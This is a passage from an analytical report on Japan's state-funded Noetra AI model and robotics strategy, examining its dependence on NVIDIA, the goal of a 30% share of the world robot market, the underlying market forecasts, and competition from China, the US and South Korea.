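Noetra isn't trying to match the best general-purpose models, so it doesn't need a centre as large as OpenAI's. It may also run short of robot recordings before it runs short of processors. But world models learn from huge amounts of video, so companies with more computing will have a clear advantage in building them.

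### The factory that stops

The main argument for spending this money is Hironobu Tamba's example of a factory that stops when it loses its foreign AI model. Asia Times also quoted his concern that companies could accidentally send confidential information abroad.

Something like the first case happened while NEDO was choosing the project's winner. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. METI announced the award to Noetra on 30 June.

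The founders did not mention the order in their joint announcement, though it would be natural for Japanese officials to cite it. Tamba's remarks, which Asia Times published in early July, were about a hypothetical factory. The founders may have wanted to avoid criticising Washington while arranging to buy American processors. The order can't have been the reason for the project, because NEDO had already given foreign trade controls that reach users in Japan as a reason for public funding in March.

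The June order makes Tamba's example much more realistic, but it is a better reason to keep a copy of a model than to train a Japanese one. A factory that had downloaded an open American or Chinese model could have kept operating through June.

A domestic model would help more over several years, if foreign developers stopped publishing new versions. NEDO's concern about "continued supply" covers this gradual loss as well as a sudden one.

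Tamba's factory couldn't switch to Noetra's model immediately, though. Its engineers would first have to adapt the model to the production line and test its safety, and unless they had done this in advance, the line would stay closed for weeks or months. The domestic model is therefore useful as a backup only if companies pay to keep it ready while the foreign one still works.

### Keeping factory data in Japan

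A company that uses a foreign AI service may have to send it pictures of unfinished products or records of how its best machines work. The CLOUD Act, an American law, lets US authorities demand data from American providers even if it is stored abroad. Data in an Anthropic data centre in Osaka would therefore stay in Japan but still be subject to American law.

A company can avoid this by running either Noetra's model or a foreign open model on its own premises. But it can't easily contribute confidential data to the original training of a foreign developer's model. Japanese manufacturers may be more willing to give such data to a company that they partly own and that operates under Japanese law. IDC considers this the real test of the project, and wants clear rules on where the data is stored and who can see it before companies hand it over.

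### What is Japanese and what isn't

| Layer | Japanese part | Foreign part | What a foreign government could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designs, such as Preferred Networks' | Noetra's processors | New processors and spare parts |
| Software | SoftBank's cloud software, Noetra's own code | NVIDIA's basic software and tools | Updates and technical help |
| Cloud | Operators and sites | Most of the equipment | Expansion |
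| Model | Design, training and weights | Some of the research | Joint research, but not use of finished models |
| Data | Factory and workplace recordings | Much of the public text and video | Very little |
| Robots | Industrial robots and many parts | Cheap humanoids, many onboard computers | Sales of machines, chips and materials |

The chips are the weakest layer until June 2028. Before NVIDIA delivers them, the American government could block or delay the order, and Noetra would have no comparable replacement. Either would be an extraordinary step against a close ally, but the case for a domestic model assumes that Japan should prepare for extraordinary restrictions, including this one.

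After delivery, Japan would be much less vulnerable to a supply cutoff, because processors keep working without the maker's permission. If 5% of them failed each year and Noetra could not get replacements, about 86% would still work after three years. The NVIDIA software would also keep running, although Noetra's engineers would have to fix bugs and security holes without NVIDIA's help. The centre would still fall behind its competitors.

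Japan's sovereignty is strongest at the model layer, because no foreign government can take back the weights once hundreds of Japanese companies have copies. NEDO will also own the rights to the software that Noetra writes.

Japan's position in robots is weaker than its reputation suggests. The plan calls for 10 million robots, more than 360 for every processor in Noetra's centre. Each will need an onboard computer, and many robot makers now use American chips for these computers. Their electric motors also need magnets made with rare-earth metals. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals and has restricted exports in past disputes, including one with Japan in 2010. Another restriction could stop Japan from building robots even if the domestic model worked.

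### "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence"

In its analysis of the centre, IDC says Japan is handing control of computing to NVIDIA while trying to keep ownership of the data and the models. It places the arrangement somewhere between the purely Japanese project that supporters praise and the dependence on one supplier that critics see, but thinks it could make Japan more dependent over time.

That could well happen, because NVIDIA sells much more than chips. In the week of the announcement, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, all investors in Noetra, committed to building on NVIDIA's open models for robots. On the same day, Japan's communications ministry (MIC) signed a letter of intent with NVIDIA on future mobile networks (*Signing of a Letter of Intent for Collaboration on 6G*, 2026). Jiji Press' *Nvidia to Expand Collaboration with Japanese Companies* also listed Toyota and Fujitsu among NVIDIA's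 partners.

NVIDIA is therefore both Noetra's main supplier and a competitor. Robot makers can use NVIDIA's models now, while Noetra's will not be of much use to them before 2028. By then they may have built their products around NVIDIA's models and have little reason to switch. Relying on those models isn't dangerous in itself, because companies can keep using any version they have downloaded. But it could leave Noetra with a sovereign model that few companies need.

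The Next Web makes a similar criticism more bluntly, writing that Japan had given the whole system to one American vendor, a trade-off that Europe had spent two years arguing about. Europe's programme of AI centres was repeatedly delayed in the meantime, so Japan's choice is at least faster.

theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* is more favourable. Its author, Amit Eyal Govrin, tests the plan on location, operation, technology, law and cost, and states that failing any one of the five breaks the chain. He then treats the NVIDIA processors as an "asterisk" on Japan's sovereignty, not as a failure, which is hard to square with his own rule. Govrin also runs a company that promotes AI on customers' own infrastructure, so he has a business interest in the idea.

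No country would meet such a rule if it were applied strictly. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan to make NVIDIA's most advanced chips. A more useful test is how long Japan could carry on after losing a foreign supplier. It could probably manage for several years if it had its own weights and data and a centre full of working processors, but it might have to stop immediately if it had only a subscription to a foreign model.

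This is the best reply to IDC's criticism, and it is mostly right. But a company with a downloaded foreign model and a few processors of its own could also carry on for years. The 1 trillion yen mainly buys Japan the ability to train the next model, and the dependence on NVIDIA matters most for that training.

### Japanese processors

Preferred Networks is the most obvious domestic alternative to NVIDIA. It rents out computing time on its own MN-Core processors and plans tests with Toyota for robots that need very fast responses from an AI model.

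Running finished models is a more realistic market for these processors than training large ones. Training requires thousands of processors to exchange results constantly, so the network and software matter almost as much as the chips, and NVIDIA has spent many years developing all three together. A robot may need only one processor to run a small model, and low power use matters more because the robot runs on a battery.

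A good Japanese chip for robots would also reduce Japan's dependence on other countries where the number of chips is largest. Some dependence would remain if a Japanese company designed the chip but needed a foreign factory to make it. Rapidus may eventually be able to make such chips in Japan.

Japan has been moving away from self-reliance in large computers. Its Fugaku supercomputer, which entered full service in 2021, runs on processors designed by Fujitsu. Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, is due around 2030 at a cost of about $740 million, with NVIDIA as a partner alongside Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN, according to Tom's Hardware.

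Buying some processors from another American company, such as AMD, would give Noetra more bargaining power over prices but no protection from American export controls. Noetra could take a cheaper precaution by making sure the small models derived from its large one run well on Japanese processors. Preferred Networks' engineers are well placed to do this, but Noetra has not announced any plan for it.

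## The goal of 30% of the world robot market

Japan also wants to sell AI robots abroad. The first goal in its AI Robotics Strategy, listed before the 10 million robots, is to win more than 30% of the world market for multi-purpose robots by 2040. The Cabinet Secretariat expects this market to be worth about 60 trillion yen by then and wants about 20 trillion of it for Japan.

Both figures were already in the draft investment roadmap of 10 March, as SEISANZAI Japan reported. *経済財政諮問会議（2026年6月24日）解説* (Nagahama, 2026) says that the growth strategy still included the 30% goal in June. The strategy applies the goal only to multi-purpose robots, although The Next Web described it as a share of the physical AI market.

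To reach 20 trillion yen, Japan's robot production would have to grow by about 23% a year for fifteen years from its 2025 level of 945 billion yen. Production grew by 21% in 2025, and orders rose by 25.7% to 1.05 trillion yen, according to the Japan Robot Association (日本ロボット工業会). But the association had expected much less, and the increase brought production only slightly above its 2018 level.

### Where the 60 trillion yen comes from

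In its January slides, METI credits the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey but doesn't name a report. In the forecast, the market stays small until about 2030 and then grows very quickly. The forecast covers humanoids, four-legged robots and "mobile manipulators", which are usually wheeled bases with arms. It excludes ordinary factory arms, drones and self-driving cars.

The slides use a rate of 150 yen to the dollar, which makes 60 trillion yen exactly $400 billion. In May 2026, DIGITIMES Asia's *McKinsey warns of pilot purgatory as robotics market eyes $400 billion* gave the same figure for 2040, so METI most likely converted a McKinsey estimate into yen. At the August 2026 exchange rate, $400 billion would be about 63 trillion yen.

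McKinsey (2026) calls its estimate for general-purpose robots, which it credits to Christian Jansen and several colleagues, the "potential size" of the market. The Japanese government "expects" a market of 60 trillion yen, which is not quite the same kind of claim. Jansen was also much less precise in McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, where he predicted an industry in the "triple-digit billions" of dollars by 2040, which could be anything from 15 trillion to 150 trillion yen.

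Other forecasts are hard to compare with METI's because most cover only humanoids and end in a different year. Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* gives a range of projections for 2035. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the bank Barclays gives a similar range and estimates today's humanoid market at $2 billion to $3 billion. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* extends to 2050.

| Source | What it covers | Year | Market size |
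|---|---|---|---|
| METI, citing McKinsey | Humanoids, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators | 2040 | $400 billion |
| Bain | Humanoids | 2035 | $38 billion to over $200 billion |
| Barclays | Humanoids | 2035 | $40 billion to $200 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids | 2050 | $5 trillion |

To reach $400 billion in 2040, the market would have to grow by 58% a year if it were $40 billion in 2035, but by only 15% a year if it were $200 billion. METI's figure is therefore possible, but the goal of 20 trillion yen depends heavily on which 2035 figure is closer to the truth. If the whole market were 30 trillion yen, a 30% share would be worth 9 trillion.

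Morgan Stanley expects companies to adopt humanoids slowly until the mid-2030s and much faster after that. Its forecast roughly matches METI's curve but puts more of the growth at the end. A delay of a few years would greatly reduce sales in 2040.

### What a third of the market would take

In its summary of the strategy, the Cabinet Secretariat says Japan aims to become a "third pole" beside the United States and China. According to METI's slides, American companies had 35.5% of the world market for service robots in 2022, Chinese companies 33.3%, European companies 15.2% and Japanese companies 11.7%. For Japan to reach a third of the market, the other countries' combined share would have to fall by about a quarter. The 2022 figures include drones, so they are only a rough guide to Japan's starting point.

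Demand within Japan could help Japanese companies reach the goal. To meet the 10 million target, workplaces might spend 7.5 trillion yen on robots in 2040, at the assumed price of 3 million yen each. If Japanese companies sold all of these robots, they would need another 12.5 trillion yen of sales abroad, or nearly a quarter of the market outside Japan. If they sold only half, they would need about 31% of the foreign market.

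To reach 30% of the world robot market, Japanese makers would have to do very well in countries where American and Chinese companies already sell, because protecting the home market would not be enough.

McKinsey's *The view to 2040 and beyond* links to an article titled "Japan's $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics". If the $100 billion refers to sales by Japanese companies, it is about 15 trillion yen, three-quarters of the government's goal.

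### Chinese, American and South Korean rivals

Chinese companies make the most humanoid robots. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, by its own count, and AGIBOT built its 5,000th robot that December. Output has probably grown a lot since. Still, Japan's domestic target alone requires an average of about 700,000 new robots a year, and many of Unitree's customers are laboratories and universities. Nobody has a mass market for these machines yet, which is one reason to think Japan isn't too late.

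METI's slides compare the money that robot start-ups have raised, in billions of yen:

| Company | Product | Recent funding round | Value of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI (US) | Humanoids | Over 150 (September 2025) | 5,900 |
| Unitree (China) | Four-legged robots and humanoids | 20–25 (June 2025) | 250 |
| Mujin (Japan) | Warehouse robots | 36.4 (December 2025) | Not given |
| Telexistence (Japan) | Robots for shops and warehouses | 23 (July 2023) | Not given |

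Lack of money alone doesn't explain why Japan has no company like Unitree. Japanese start-ups have little money compared with Figure AI, but Unitree raised less in its June round than Mujin did in December, and it was already selling a humanoid for $5,900. China has the advantage of a dense network of suppliers to its electric car industry and customers who have been quick to try new machines.

The slides also report that Tesla spent about $4.5 billion on research and $11.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2024. These sums cover the whole company, which mostly makes cars, so they are a poor guide to spending on its Optimus humanoid, but they do show how much a large carmaker could put into robots if it chose to.

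General-purpose robot companies raised more than $1 billion in 2024, five times as much as in 2022, according to McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* Figure AI then raised about that much in a single round. Venture capital for robotics of all kinds reached $40.7 billion in 2025, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

China's government has made AI in physical machines a national priority and set up a $138 billion venture capital fund. The fund is about twice the combined public and private investment that Japan projects for physical AI, but it also covers other high-tech industries, and McKinsey gives no separate figure for robots.

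South Korea's industry ministry brought companies and universities together in the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025, with a plan for more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) of public and private investment by 2030. Hyundai is probably the country's strongest company in this field. It controls the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, having bought its stake in 2021 from SoftBank Group, the parent of the telecoms company that helped found Noetra. In January 2026, Hyundai announced plans for a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

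### SoftBank's blocked purchase

SoftBank Group is trying to return to robotics through an acquisition. In October 2025 it agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the robot business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company that had planned to list the business separately (ABB, 2025). The price is more than twice METI's first award to Noetra and AIST.

ABB's robot business had about 7,000 employees and $2.3 billion of revenue in 2024, and its operating profit was about 12% of revenue, according to ABB. SoftBank Group would pay about 2.3 times the business's annual revenue to buy it. Investors valued Figure AI at seven times as much as ABB's robot business, although Figure AI had sold very few robots.

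On 4 November 2026, SoftBank Group learned that the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the acquisition in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*. Three days later, the companies had still not explained what this meant for the rest of the deal.

Leaving out China would make the business much less valuable. ABB's three main robot factories are in China, Sweden and the United States, and China is by far the largest market for industrial robots. SoftBank Group would have to separate the Chinese operations, renegotiate the price or give up the deal.

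The deal's effect on the 30% goal depends on how officials measure Japan's share, which the strategy doesn't specify. If they go by the company's nationality, as in the surveys behind the 70% figure for industrial robots, the purchase would raise Japan's share without increasing production in Japan. Counting robots by where they are made would tie the goal more closely to Japanese jobs and factories.

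SoftBank Group also has stakes in other robot companies, including AutoStore in Norway, Agile Robots in Germany and Skild AI in the United States, according to Vision Systems Design's *SoftBank Acquires ABB Robotics to Boost AI-Enabled Automation*. Skild AI develops general-purpose robot software and could compete with Noetra, whose best-connected owner is a SoftBank Group subsidiary.

### What other Japanese companies are doing

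Japan's established robot makers have moved more cautiously, mainly by adding AI to machines they already sell. In December 2025, Fanuc published software that lets developers control its robot arms through ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot programs. This matters because outside AI developers had often found more open machines easier to work with. That same month, Yaskawa agreed with SoftBank's telecoms company to develop uses for physical AI, starting with robots in office buildings.

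Kawasaki has been more adventurous. It has developed humanoids for years, and at the World Expo in Osaka in April 2025 it presented Corleo, a four-legged machine for people to ride. But Corleo was a concept and isn't suited to warehouse work.

Honda once had the world's best-known humanoid, Asimo, which it retired in 2022. Honda's clearest commitment to AI robots since 2025 is its stake in Noetra. Toyota's research institute in the United States has focused on software. In August 2025, the institute and Boston Dynamics demonstrated a single AI model that controlled the whole body of the Atlas humanoid as it walked and moved objects. Toyota's contribution was very good, but the robot belonged to Boston Dynamics, which is under South Korean control.

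The start-up Telexistence agreed in August 2025 to develop a humanoid called Astra with Seven-Eleven Japan, and aims to have it working in shops from 2029. This is close to what the government means by a "teaching customer". One robot in each of the chain's more than 20,000 shops in Japan would provide over a quarter of the ministries' 2030 target for retail, but a 2029 launch leaves hardly any time to install that many.

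### Parts, complete robots and software

Japan is strongest in robot parts. Nabtesco has for years estimated its share of the precision reduction gears in medium and large industrial robots at about 60%. Reduction gears turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement that a joint needs, and cheap ones have play that makes an arm inaccurate. Japanese companies also make good motors and sensors.

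According to the minutes of METI's expert panel on 12 March, a member named Kawaharazuka called for urgent action to make motors, reduction gears, sensors and LiDAR (laser distance sensors) in Japan, because Japan might be cut off from foreign suppliers.

Selling parts may be the most realistic way for Japan to profit from AI robots, but it won't do much to help Japan reach the 30% target. METI's forecast is for sales of finished robots, so if Unitree sold a humanoid with Japanese gears in every joint, the sale would count towards China's share. Chinese parts suppliers are also improving, and a robot that costs $5,900 can't include expensive gears.

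Japan's complete robots are strong in factories but weak almost everywhere else. The Cabinet Secretariat warns that being slow to adopt AI could eventually damage the factory robot business too. An experienced customer might accept a less accurate robot arm if it took an hour to set up instead of three weeks.

Another part of the government is backing humanoids specifically. The Moonshot programme, which funds long-term research, aims to develop robots that learn by themselves and live with people by 2050. An official review found that work on AI humanoids had accelerated mainly in the United States and China (Yasuo 國吉, 2026, *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*). The government extended the programme for five years but changed its target. The reviewers favoured humanoids because people design tools and buildings for the human body. METI's strategy leaves the choice of legs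 or wheels open, which is more sensible for robots that must be useful by 2030.

Japan's weakest layer is software. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) reported in a June 2026 presentation on livestock farming, *畜産におけるEmbodied AIの活用可能性*, that it was still short of data and of places where it could keep collecting data and testing models under real conditions. Japan has plenty of farms, factories and shops, so the problem is mostly getting access to them.

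### Is competition moving towards Japan's strengths?

The government justifies the 30% goal by arguing that skill on site will matter more in robots than scale. The Cabinet Secretariat describes this skill as the ability to combine AI, hardware, control and safety in one system and keep improving it at work. It says other countries can't easily copy what Japanese companies have learned over decades.

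Sarthak Vaish, an associate partner at McKinsey, said in 2026 that humanoid hardware was ready but the organisations meant to use it were not, according to DIGITIMES Asia. If so, the hard part is fitting a robot into a hospital's routines or a factory's safety rules, and a company with forty years of experience on factory floors has an advantage over one known mainly for impressive demonstration videos. The π0.5 experiments also suggested that variety matters more than quantity in robot data, and Japan doesn't need to outspend everyone to collect varied recordings.

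The best evidence to the contrary comes from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). That was about 295,000 machines, more than six times the 44,500 installed in Japan. Chinese makers also outsold foreign ones in China for the first time. Installing so many robots gives Chinese engineers more of the on-site experience that is supposed to be Japan's advantage.

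Most of these are conventional robots, whose repetitive movements aren't very useful for training AI. They matter more for the experienced integrators, demanding customers and large parts orders they produce. If Chinese companies put AI robots into the same factories, they will get training data as well. Morgan Stanley expects China to have about 302 million humanoids by 2050, nearly four times as many as the United States. A forecast that far ahead is mostly guesswork, but Japan is unlikely to end up with more workplace data than China.

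The government's argument also fits poorly with its own explanation for Japan's decline in service robots, which it blames partly on Japanese makers being slow to adopt interchangeable modules. If modular designs become dominant again, much of the skill will be in choosing and connecting standard parts, and Japan's habit of refining a whole machine for one purpose could be a handicap.

Better AI could weaken the argument further. Jansen told McKinsey that by 2040 robots would be able to switch tasks within hours after watching others do them. Such robots would need much less help from experienced integrators. Safety, maintenance and reliability would still matter, and Japanese companies are good at all of them, but customers may not pay three times as much for them.

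The argument is most convincing for work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as machining, surgery or dismantling a nuclear plant, and least convincing for carrying boxes and cleaning floors, where the government expects most of the early sales. In a Reuters interview reported by The Next Web, Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, called the project a "last chance" for Japan in AI. That seems too pessimistic for parts and specialised machines, where Japan already has customers, but it may be about right for cheap general-purpose robots.

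### Do the 10 million robots have to be Japanese?

Robots imported from China or elsewhere would count toward the target of 10 million. The strategy aims to "introduce" the robots in Japan, and its main text contains neither a ban on imports nor a minimum share of domestic parts.

The government clearly doesn't want that to happen on a large scale. It wants a supply chain in Japan that can develop, mass-produce and maintain robots, without relying too much on any particular country or company. In a note in its January slides, METI more bluntly described investment in Japanese robot hardware as essential for dealing with "countries of concern". METI didn't name any, but China is the only obvious candidate among the large robot makers.

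Officials could use the planned safety certification and data controls to discourage imports without banning them. For example, certification could require makers to keep all recordings in Japan and open their software to inspection. These requirements would be awkward for a Chinese company and easy to defend on security grounds. Public buyers such as the Self-Defense Forces could also choose domestic machines.

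Each of these steps would make it harder to reach 10 million. At the price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the robots would cost about 9 trillion yen instead of 30 trillion, which would just fit within the projected investment in physical AI. The cheap humanoid can't do most of the jobs in the ministries' plans, but a small supermarket or care home will notice such a large price gap.

The government hopes to avoid choosing between deploying more robots and protecting Japan's share of the world market by helping Japanese makers lower their prices in time. If they don't, a ministry that is behind on its robot numbers will be tempted to allow more imports, and METI to restrict them. The strategy doesn't say which goal comes first.
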